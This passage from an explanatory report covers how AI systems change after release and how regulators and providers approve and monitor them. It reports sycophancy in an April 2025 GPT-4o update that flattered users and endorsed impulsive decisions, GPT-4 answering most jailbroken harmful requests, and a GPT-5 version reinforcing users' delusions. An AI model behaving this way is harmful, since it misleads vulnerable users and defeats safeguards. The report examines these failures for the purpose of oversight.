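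| Task | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones (1,000 numbers) | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Questions from the US medical licensing exam | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Programs that worked exactly as delivered (50 problems) | 52% | 10% |
| The same programs with any surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Questions answered by an agent that searches Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% |
| Sensitive questions that the model should refuse but answered | 21% | 5% |
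| The same questions inside a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards | 78% | 31% |

Chance can't explain changes this large. Chen and colleagues ran each version of the older GPT-3.5 twice on an opinion survey. Answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, compared with 27% between the two versions.

It is less clear what the changes mean. The first version of the study used only prime numbers. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". This change of guess looked like a collapse in ability because the study tested only primes, but it would have looked like a great improvement if the study had tested only their composites.

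The revised study, which the table follows, used 500 primes and 500 composites, and the drop remained. But most of its composites were easy to identify. About 95% of the composites in its range have a factor below 30, and more than half are even. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with such small factors. A model could therefore score well on the revised study by spotting the easy composites and calling everything else prime.

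The number of working programs fell because the output format changed. The June version put extra marks around its code, probably to display it neatly on a web page, and the automated judge rejected anything that wasn't code. Without the marks, the June version solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March version 26. Format may also explain some of the search agent's improvement, because the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form the agent's software couldn't read.

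Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but its capabilities had not. They added that the effect on users can be much the same as if it had become less capable. If a customer's software runs the code exactly as delivered, its success rate falls from 52% to 10%.

#### The sycophantic GPT-4o

A new version can also get good test results and still be worse than the one it replaces. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated GPT-4o that flattered them, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

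OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release the update. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the test results and user feedback more weight than the expert testers' impressions.

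The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users had the same weakness because it also relied partly on ratings and preferences. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release.

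### Faults around an unchanged model

A product can get worse while the model's weights stay the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had become less capable. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the surrounding software:

| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
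| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less intelligent answers |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, which a bug then repeated at every turn | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
| An instruction to keep text short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The changes didn't affect customers who used the models through Anthropic's API, the interface that other companies' software uses. The changes would therefore have made a certificate for Claude Code inaccurate, but not one for the model.

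Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks and seen no loss. The 3% drop appeared only when it ran a broader set of evaluations while investigating the complaints. Some users had gathered their own evidence. InfoQ (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool's behaviour had shifted.

Faults in serving software can also change what users get without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes three such faults. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, in a compiler, could remove the most likely next word from consideration. An earlier workaround had hidden the compiler fault until engineers removed the workaround,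 thinking they had solved the underlying problem.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of requests affected at first probably also contributed. The misrouting began on 5 August and initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. If a model normally answers 90% of questions correctly and every misrouted request fails, its score drops to 89.3%. On a test of 1,000 questions, that drop is less than one standard error. The fault became far easier to see after a routine change on 29 August, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Some users were affected much more than the averages suggest, because the system tended to send their follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

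### Served models that differ from the published ones

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama, but the larger ones need expensive hardware, so many customers pay another company to run them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checked whether these companies serve the model that Meta published. The study examined 31 endpoints from nine companies in summer 2024. Each endpoint offered one of four Llama models. Each test used 20 to 25 prompts and compared about ten answers per prompt from the endpoint with about ten from Meta's own weights.

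Two sets of answers will differ even if they come from the same model, because the model picks its words partly at random. The test therefore asks whether answers from different sets are less alike than answers from the same set. In simplified form, the similarity of two answers is the share of positions at which they have the same character, and the test statistic is:

difference = average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

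If the same model wrote both sets, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. If answers match at 30% of positions within each set but at only 26% between the sets, the difference is 0.30 + 0.30 − 2 × 0.26 = 0.08. To check whether chance could produce a difference this large, a tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles many times and count how often the piles differ by at least that much.

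Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, although Gao and colleagues accepted a match with Meta's weights at either of two common levels of numerical precision. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. One differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. Different answers aren't always worse, though. On programming problems, the size of the difference explained only about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy diverged. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The paper discloses this and states that the company didn't know about the work before its release.

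*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the same test on "shadow APIs", which claim to offer well-known models. One API's supposed GPT-5 gave answers that were statistically distinguishable from the official model's on both mathematics and science questions.

#### Watching for changes over time

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested 189 endpoints every hour for over four months in total. Each time, they sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens. Almost any change to a model shifts these probabilities slightly. On small models that the researchers had altered, the method could detect a single step of further training. Running it hourly would cost about 14 cents a year.

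The researchers found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every 14 months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, although one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

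The method detects changes but doesn't show whether they matter. One of the 37 changes was probably superficial, affecting only how the system divides text into tokens. The method also works only where a service reports probabilities, as 23% of the reachable endpoints on one large gateway did.

Some model names are designed to refer to different versions over time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT models in 20-turn conversations in which another language model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. The GPT-5 tests used a name ending in "latest", which OpenAI can point at a newer version. The study compared results from August and October 2025 for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October,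 the ratio was roughly reversed.

The ratios are rough because the study used so few conversations and a language model as the grader. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also objects that neither this study nor Chen and colleagues' gives the resolution of its measurement. This is a minor problem when the change is this large, but it would be serious if such a study reported no change, because readers couldn't tell how big a change it might have missed.

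### Different patients and different users

Medicine has the clearest cases of systems that got worse without being altered. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The pandemic had changed who was in the hospital, and the program was raising too many false alarms.

Performance can also decline gradually, as treatments, preventive care and patients change. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* separates gradual decline from sudden shocks in a risk algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationwide. It compares the algorithm's scores on six metrics, including sensitivity, precision and accuracy, between 2016 and 2018, before the pandemic, and between 2019 and 2020.

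Using several metrics is sensible because a decline in performance may show up in one but not another. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* examined models that predict death after surgery, which happens to about 1% of patients. During the pandemic, AUROC hardly changed for at least one type of model, while the trade-off between precision and sensitivity became much worse. The data came from a single centre with few patients in the first wave.

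Suppose the clinic in the melanoma example starts inviting younger people, and the share with melanoma falls from 1% to 0.2%. If the tool still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, screening 10,000 people gives 18 correct alarms and 499 false ones, so precision drops from 15.4% to 3.5%. AUROC would stay the same, because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

Some models stay accurate over time. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* tested a lung cancer model on patients from a later period than those used to build it. Its predicted risks still matched the actual death rates without adjustment, even though the pandemic had delayed treatment. This was a research model, so doctors weren't acting on its predictions. If they had been, the outcomes could have changed.

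Users' habits can change as well. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much a year earlier. A shift like this can make an old threshold too lenient. In the earlier example about medicine doses, the tolerable failure rate depended on the share of conversations that concern a dose. If that share rises tenfold, the same chatbot with the same score does ten times as much harm.

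Other users adapt to get around the safeguards. Chen and colleagues tried the most popular jailbreak from a public website that collected them. Once somebody posts a prompt that works, a chatbot can quickly become less safe without any change to its software.

### The argument against one-off verdicts

These cases support a general argument against approving an AI system once, by comparing a test result with a fixed cut-off:

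1. A verdict applies to one version of a system under stated conditions.
2. After release, both the version and the conditions change.
3. A result from before a change need not hold after it.
4. Therefore the verdict lapses.

A verdict applies to one version almost by definition, but it can be hard to establish what that version is. The model's name isn't enough. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o behaved harmfully nearly twice as much through the API as in ChatGPT, although OpenAI offers that API model for evaluating the chat version's behaviour. As with agents and their scaffolds, a verdict has to name the complete product. The stated conditions can still be broad. For example, a test that covers several hospitals and types of camera supports a verdict that still holds when the camera changes.

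Many systems and their conditions of use both change after release, but this isn't true of all systems. Chauvin and colleagues saw no change at 160 of the 189 endpoints they monitored, though they monitored most of them for only a few months. The makers of medical software can lock a version, as IDx did for its retinopathy trial. Conditions such as the mix of patients are harder to keep constant, but they may change too little to matter.

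The third premise is only that a result may not hold after an update, and the evidence supports it. Whether the result holds depends on the size of the change and how far the original score was above the threshold. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4% after an update. Both versions would pass at a threshold of 80%, but only the earlier one would pass at 85%. Even when the average is stable, many individual answers can change. On this exam, 12.2% of the answers changed, and the June version made more new mistakes than it corrected.

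The conclusion is therefore too strong. After a change, the old test is no longer enough to support the verdict, even though the verdict may still be true. Somebody has to show either that the change was harmless or that the new version still passes. Similarly, a car's roadworthiness certificate expires after a fixed period, although many cars would pass again the next day.

A standard can keep a fixed cut-off even though a pass can expire. If a melanoma tool must find 95% of cancers, it can face the same requirement every year, with new patients in the test. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore calls for monitoring after release as well as testing beforehand. But if a system's use changes, as with the medicine doses, a committee has to recalculate the threshold and repeat the test.

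### Freezing a version

If new versions are the problem, a provider can stop making them, or at least keep the approved one available. Many AI companies offer dated versions of their models for this purpose, and in some cases these seem to stay unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues detected no change at OpenAI's endpoints, including one dated August 2024 that they watched from June to December 2025.

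A product that uses a dated model can still change. The serving faults of August 2025 affected several Claude models whose versions hadn't changed, and the Claude Code problems of 2026 came from software outside the models. To freeze the whole product, a provider would also have to keep the system prompt, tools, settings and serving software unchanged.

Freezing a model also preserves its faults. A company that kept the March 2023 version of GPT-4 because it handled prime numbers better would also have kept one that answered 78% of the jailbroken requests, compared with 31% for the June version. If a rule had required a laboratory to approve each new version of GPT-4o before it replaced the last, the sycophantic update might never have come out. But if the laboratory's tests had missed the problem, as OpenAI's did, the rule would also have delayed the update's withdrawal. Such a rule therefore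 needs an exception that lets a company return quickly to an earlier approved version.

Freezing a model does not protect it against drift and can do harm. The sepsis program had trouble in April 2020 because it stayed the same after its patients changed. Continued learning is meant to solve this by letting a model adjust to new patients. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes such models for people in hospital with Covid-19. But each adjustment produces a new version that nobody has approved, so a regulator has to choose between a model that may be out of date and one that may have learned something wrong.

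Keeping old versions available also costs money, and customers can't count on having them for long. Narayanan and Kapoor reported that in 2023 OpenAI maintained its dated versions for only a few months, so developers had to switch to newer ones regularly. A hospital that wants ten years of stability could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines. The hospital would then have to find and fix security holes in the serving software, and each fix would be another change to the approved system.

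## Rules for approving and monitoring systems that change

If a hospital needed approval for every security fix, it would have to run unpatched software while it waited. Regulators can avoid this by approving planned changes in advance, or by requiring a new assessment only after a large change. Neither approach detects drift, so regulators also ask providers to monitor systems in use.

### Approving changes in advance

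In the United States, a company that significantly changes a medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. Since December 2022 the law has offered an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company submits the plan with its application for the device, and if the FDA authorises both, it can later make the planned changes without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three parts, which might look like this for the melanoma tool:

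| Part of the plan | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes | Retrain every year on new photographs; accept pictures from a new model of dermoscope |
| Modification protocol | How the company will collect data, retrain, test and release, with acceptance criteria | Release a version only if it finds at least 465 of 500 melanomas from clinics that supplied no training data |
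| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the company will limit the risks | New photographs may come mostly from light-skinned patients, so report results for each skin tone |

The plan doesn't cover a version that fails the acceptance criteria. According to the December 2024 edition of the guidance, the FDA would generally treat a device that departs from its plan as illegal to sell. Changes must also keep the device within its intended use: a plan could let the melanoma tool accept a new camera, but not start diagnosing rashes. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, though *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan is not "blanket permission for autonomous learning". The FDA suggests that companies set boundaries on how far such software may change.

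The guidance recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the last modified one. The comparison with the original guards against biocreep, in which small losses in performance from one version to the next can add up.

#### An update to lung software

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, checks CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. Version 1 used only the scan, and version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the software uses version 1.

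*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. The plan required sensitivity above 30%, specificity above 80%, and a confidence interval that ruled out a loss of ten percentage points on either measure.

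| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed, although the trial didn't show that it was better. It found 37 of the 83 patients, three more than version 1. A version that found three fewer than version 1 would probably have passed too if the ten-point margin had been the only criterion. But 31 out of 83 is 37%, which isn't significantly above 30% in a group this small, so that version would have failed the fixed minimum. A plan benefits from both kinds of criterion.

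IMVARIA had used the same 300 patients to validate version 1. Testing both versions on identical cases makes the comparison more precise, but the set becomes less reliable as a test the more it is reused. A company that tried ten candidate versions on the same patients and released the best would be choosing partly by luck. The scans also date from 2005 to 2018, so the test can't show whether either version's performance has drifted since.

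#### Few companies use the plans

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Dabek and colleagues counted 43 devices with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) among the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity. However, the FDA authorised the first plan only in the third quarter of 2023 and finalised its guidance in December 2024, so many companies had to apply before they knew what a plan should contain. Others may not intend to change their software. Dabek and colleagues could find all four elements they looked for, including a plan for notifying users, in 72% of the 43 plans.

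### Reassessment after a substantial modification

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

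That exception resembles the FDA's plans, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. A provider might write "we will retrain the model regularly" and claim that this covers everything. *Article 96* obliges the Commission to write guidelines on the subject (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) works through some hard cases. CERRE is a European think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or comments. One case is a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs:

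| Change | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| The retailer also ranks existing staff for promotion, using attendance data and a new video feature | Probably, unless the original assessment covered it |
| It uses the unchanged software for all its vacancies | Unclear, since more people are affected but the purpose is similar |
| It retrains the model on the past year's applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between groups | Unclear |
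| It lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings menu | Unclear, since no code changes but the risks may |
| The vendor replaces the underlying language model, which significantly affects accuracy | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |

If the retailer makes a substantial modification, it legally becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, including the new assessment.

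CERRE suggests that guidelines list examples on both sides of the line and, where feasible, use performance thresholds. A threshold would help with the retrained model. If the original assessment had set a maximum gap in accuracy between groups, the retailer could measure the gap again and know whether compliance was affected. A threshold would help less with the extension to all vacancies, because a test built for shop assistants may not measure how well the software ranks accountants.

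CERRE also wants routine updates to stay outside the rule, so that providers aren't afraid to improve their systems. But small changes can add up. If a system starts at 94% and each update lowers its score by one point, no single update looks substantial, but the fifth takes it below a 90% threshold. CERRE therefore raises the possibility of periodically checking whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial one, while warning that this would add to providers' work.

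Changing one product can also cause harm in another. In CERRE's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward afterwards. The maker of the first system retrains it and improves its accuracy. A "high-risk" score now means something different, so the ward system may miss patients who are getting worse, even though it hasn't changed. Neither maker has clearly made a substantial modification. The hospital is best placed to notice the problem, and it could protect itself by testing the two systems together whenever either one changes.

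#### Fine-tuned general-purpose models

A separate rule covers companies that modify somebody else's general-purpose model. Under Commission guidelines summarised in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company becomes the provider of a model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

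Fine-tuning rarely uses close to a third of the compute used to train the original model. The earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on a billion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁰, or 0.01% as many, and reaching a third would take more than 3 trillion tokens. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* expects few modifications to qualify. But a small amount of training can remove a model's safeguards, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warns that the compute test may miss changes that take little compute but greatly alter behaviour and risk.

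Under these guidelines, the original developer's updates never create a new model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). By that rule, the sycophantic GPT-4o counts as the same model as the version it replaced. The developer's duties continue throughout the model's life, but an update doesn't by itself trigger a new assessment like the one in Article 43(4).

### Software updates in vehicles

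Carmakers also change products after approval, often through over-the-air software updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) has covered software updates since January 2021 and requires approval of the manufacturer's update process as well as the vehicle. *UNECE R156*, a guide by the software company itemis, explains that a manufacturer must pass an audit of its update management system before it can get a vehicle type approved. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must always be able to show which version of the software the vehicles run and whether an update affects the approval. According to a presentation by Zastrow (2021) of the carmaker Stellantis, if an update does affect the approval, the authority extends it or grants a new one.

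The manufacturer gives the software behind each regulated function an identification number, the RXSWIN, which an inspector can read from the car. UL's *Software update management systems according to UNECE R156* uses steering as an example, which has its own UN regulation and so its own number. A proposed interpretation in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* would require a number for every regulation that the authority assesses, unless the manufacturer plans no updates to the system it covers.

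AI services could use something similar. A customer who buys access to a model whose name ends in "latest" can't tell which version gave yesterday's answers. An identifier that changed whenever the provider altered the weights, system prompt, tools or serving software would let a laboratory state exactly what it had tested. It wouldn't reveal an accidental fault or drift, because the provider wouldn't have knowingly changed anything.

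### Monitoring in use

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and to plan how they will do so. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems, which would cover the hospital example. The duty takes effect with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest. The article doesn't specify a metric, a sample size or a point at which the provider must act.

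The FDA hasn't settled these details either. *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for detecting drift after release. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA observed that companies evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked hospitals and companies which metrics they track, where their data come from, what triggers a closer look, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. Comments closed in December 2025, and the agency stressed that it was not proposing a policy.

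A periodic audit is the simplest form of monitoring. New York City, for instance, requires a yearly bias audit of hiring software. An outside auditor can use new test cases and doesn't depend on the provider's records. But if a system gets worse at a random point in the year, it runs in that state for an average of six months before the next audit.

#### Why weekly checks raise false alarms

Suppose a chatbot gave acceptable answers to 92% of questions when it was approved, and the standard requires 90%. Each week the provider grades 200 randomly chosen answers from real conversations. If the true rate is still 92%, it should find about 16 failures a week, though the number will vary by chance. The provider raises an alarm at 23 or more failures, which would happen by chance in 5% of weeks if the rate had not changed.

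Over a year of independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁵² = 93%

On average there will be two or three false alarms a year. Raising an alarm whenever the week's score is below 90% would be worse, because each week would have a 12% chance of a false alarm, or about six a year. After that many false alarms, staff may be slower to investigate the next alarm.

#### Control charts

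Factories have used control charts since the 1920s, when the physicist Walter Shewhart devised them. The provider plots each week's failures on a chart with a line at the expected number and a limit three standard deviations above it. For 200 answers at a failure rate of 8%, the expected number is 16 and the standard deviation is √(200 × 0.08 × 0.92), or 3.84. The limit is therefore 16 + 3 × 3.84 = 27.5, and the provider acts at 28 failures or more.

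A false alarm now occurs only about once in seven years, but the chart is slow to detect small declines. If the true rate falls to 89%, a typical week has 22 failures, and it takes nine weeks on average for one to reach 28. The chart tests each week separately, so a run of slightly bad weeks doesn't raise an alarm unless one of them reaches 28.

#### The cumulative-sum test

The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up those small excesses. The provider picks a reference value between the normal number of failures and the number it wants to detect. Here 18 is halfway between 16 (a 92% pass rate) and 20 (a 90% pass rate). Each week it updates a running sum:

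new sum = max(0, old sum + failures − 18)

Good weeks reduce the sum, but never below zero, so a long good spell can't hide a later decline. The provider raises an alarm when the sum reaches 20. In this invented example, the true rate falls from 92% to 89% at the start of week 5:

| Week | Failures out of 200 | Failures − 18 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | +1 | 1 |
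| 3 | 14 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | 17 | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 21 | +3 | 3 |
| 6 | 24 | +6 | 9 |
| 7 | 20 | +2 | 11 |
| 8 | 26 | +8 | 19 |
| 9 | 22 | +4 | 23 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the fifth week after the fall, although no single week reached the control chart's limit of 28. The sum was last at zero in week 4, which suggests that the trouble began in week 5, so engineers know which update to examine.

The three rules compare as follows. The figures are averages, and those for the cumulative sum are approximate:

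| True rate of acceptable answers | Alarm at 23 failures | Control chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92%, no change | False alarm every 20 weeks | False alarm every 7 years | False alarm every 17 years |
| 90% | Detected in 4 weeks | 23 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 89% | 2 weeks | 9 weeks | 5–6 weeks |
| 88% | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 80% | 1 week | 1 week | 1 week |

The cumulative sum detects small declines sooner than the control chart and raises fewer false alarms. The two methods perform about equally when performance collapses to 80%, and many factories run both. Lowering the alarm level shortens the delay in detecting a decline but raises more false alarms, and no setting removes the delay entirely.

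An alarm indicates that the rate has probably changed, but the rate may still be 90% or higher. To check, the provider could grade 1,000 new answers and apply the standard's decision rule to the result.

Answers from the same week may be related, for example when a news story prompts thousands of similar questions, and the counts then vary more than the formula allows, so providers should set their limits from several months of ordinary weeks. They shouldn't keep updating the expected number to match recent results, because it would then move with a slow decline and could hide it. Monitoring many groups also produces more false alarms. With 24 groups of users and a separate weekly sample of 200 for each, even the control chart would raise three or four false alarms a year.

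### When the right answer comes late or never

These methods require someone to establish which outputs were wrong. Checking a chatbot's answers is quick, but checking the system that predicts deaths within 30 days of surgery means waiting a month for the outcomes, which adds four weeks to every delay in the table. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays.

Sometimes nobody finds out whether a system's output was correct. In the melanoma example, the tool flags 585 of 10,000 people. Dermatologists examine them, so the clinic soon learns how many have melanoma. The tool also clears 9,415 people, ten of whom have melanoma, and nobody examines them. The clinic could call some back, but if it checks 500 of them at random, there is a 58% chance that it finds none of the ten. It could do better by choosing mostly people whose scores were just below the operating threshold, as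 long as it also samples some of the others and weights the results. Or it could wait a year or two and look for its patients in a cancer registry.

In the meantime, the provider can watch proxies, which are quantities that it can measure immediately and that may move when performance does. Examples are the age of the patients, the share that the tool flags, and how often doctors overrule it. The share flagged illustrates what a proxy can miss. With 2,000 patients a week, the tool normally flags about 117, give or take 10:

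| What happens to the tool | Patients flagged per week |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 117 |
| Specificity falls from 95% to 90% | 216 |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% | 111 |

The clinic would notice the extra false alarms in the first week, but it would probably not notice that the tool had started to miss four cancers in ten. Melanoma is so rare that the drop in alarms would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. Changes in the inputs don't reliably show a loss of accuracy either. A clinic may get younger patients without the tool becoming less accurate, or the tool may fail on a new type of lesion while the patients' ages stay the same.

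Proxies are therefore most useful for deciding when to collect real diagnoses early. A language model that grades a chatbot's answers is also a proxy, and the provider should keep the grader's version fixed. Otherwise, an update to the grader could look like a change in the chatbot.

### Changes that nobody planned

A change control plan works when the company can list what it will alter and test the effects. Critics object that nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, because a new version may behave differently in thousands of ways. CERRE adds that such systems usually have no initial conformity assessment for a single intended purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a modification. An AI agent might even start screening job applicants as part of a larger task without anyone deciding to use it for that.

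A narrower plan is still possible for a product built on such a model. A pharmacy's plan for its chatbot might allow a switch to any new base model, provided that the chatbot passes the same test of 1,000 dosage questions and a second test of requests it should refuse. This plan limits the results instead of the technical changes, but it can miss a fault nobody thought to test for. For example, a plan based on OpenAI's required tests would have let the sycophantic update through.

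Monitoring can detect some unforeseen faults, but only after they have affected people. If the chatbot in the worked example has 10,000 conversations a day, it gives about 10,500 more unacceptable answers than usual in the five weeks before the alarm. For a medical tool, some equivalent errors would be missed cancers. This is a serious objection to relying on monitoring alone, and developers can limit the damage in two ways.

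#### Staged release

In a staged release, the provider gives the new version to a small share of users, checks the results, and then expands in steps. How quickly it detects a decline depends on how many answers it grades, not on how many people use the system. If 1% of conversations, or 700 a week, go to the new version, the provider can still grade 200 of them. Detection still takes five weeks, but the new version produces about 105 extra unacceptable answers in that time instead of 10,500. The provider can also compare the two versions in the same week, so it doesn't mistake a change in what people ask for a change in the model.

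The early users must resemble the later ones, but volunteers and employees often don't. Small stages are also likely to miss rare harms. If the new version does something dangerous once in 10,000 conversations, a four-week stage at 1% of traffic has only a 24% chance of including one case. Harms that develop slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, may not appear before the provider moves to the next stage. OpenAI's small trial didn't reveal the sycophancy either.

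The law can also discourage staged releases. CERRE explains that the AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 lets providers test high-risk systems on real people if they have a registered plan, informed consent and official oversight. General-purpose models have no equivalent route, so it is unclear when giving some users a new version counts as a test and when as a release. Regulators should clarify this, because a rule that makes a release to 1% of users as burdensome as a full one encourages providers to skip the smaller stage.

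#### Rollback

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is fast if the provider has kept that version ready to run and has decided beforehand what will trigger the rollback, such as an alarm from the cumulative sum. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within four days of its release. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a vehicle to restore the previous software or enter a safe state if an update fails to install. This requirement doesn't help if the update installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly.

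A provider can't roll back a model that people have downloaded, and restoring an old version doesn't correct drift. Rollback can also disrupt other systems that depend on the model. If the hospital's ward alarm has been adjusted to the new risk scores, restoring the old scores makes the alarm's settings wrong again. The hospital would have to restore the earlier versions of both systems, which it can do only if it has recorded which versions worked together.
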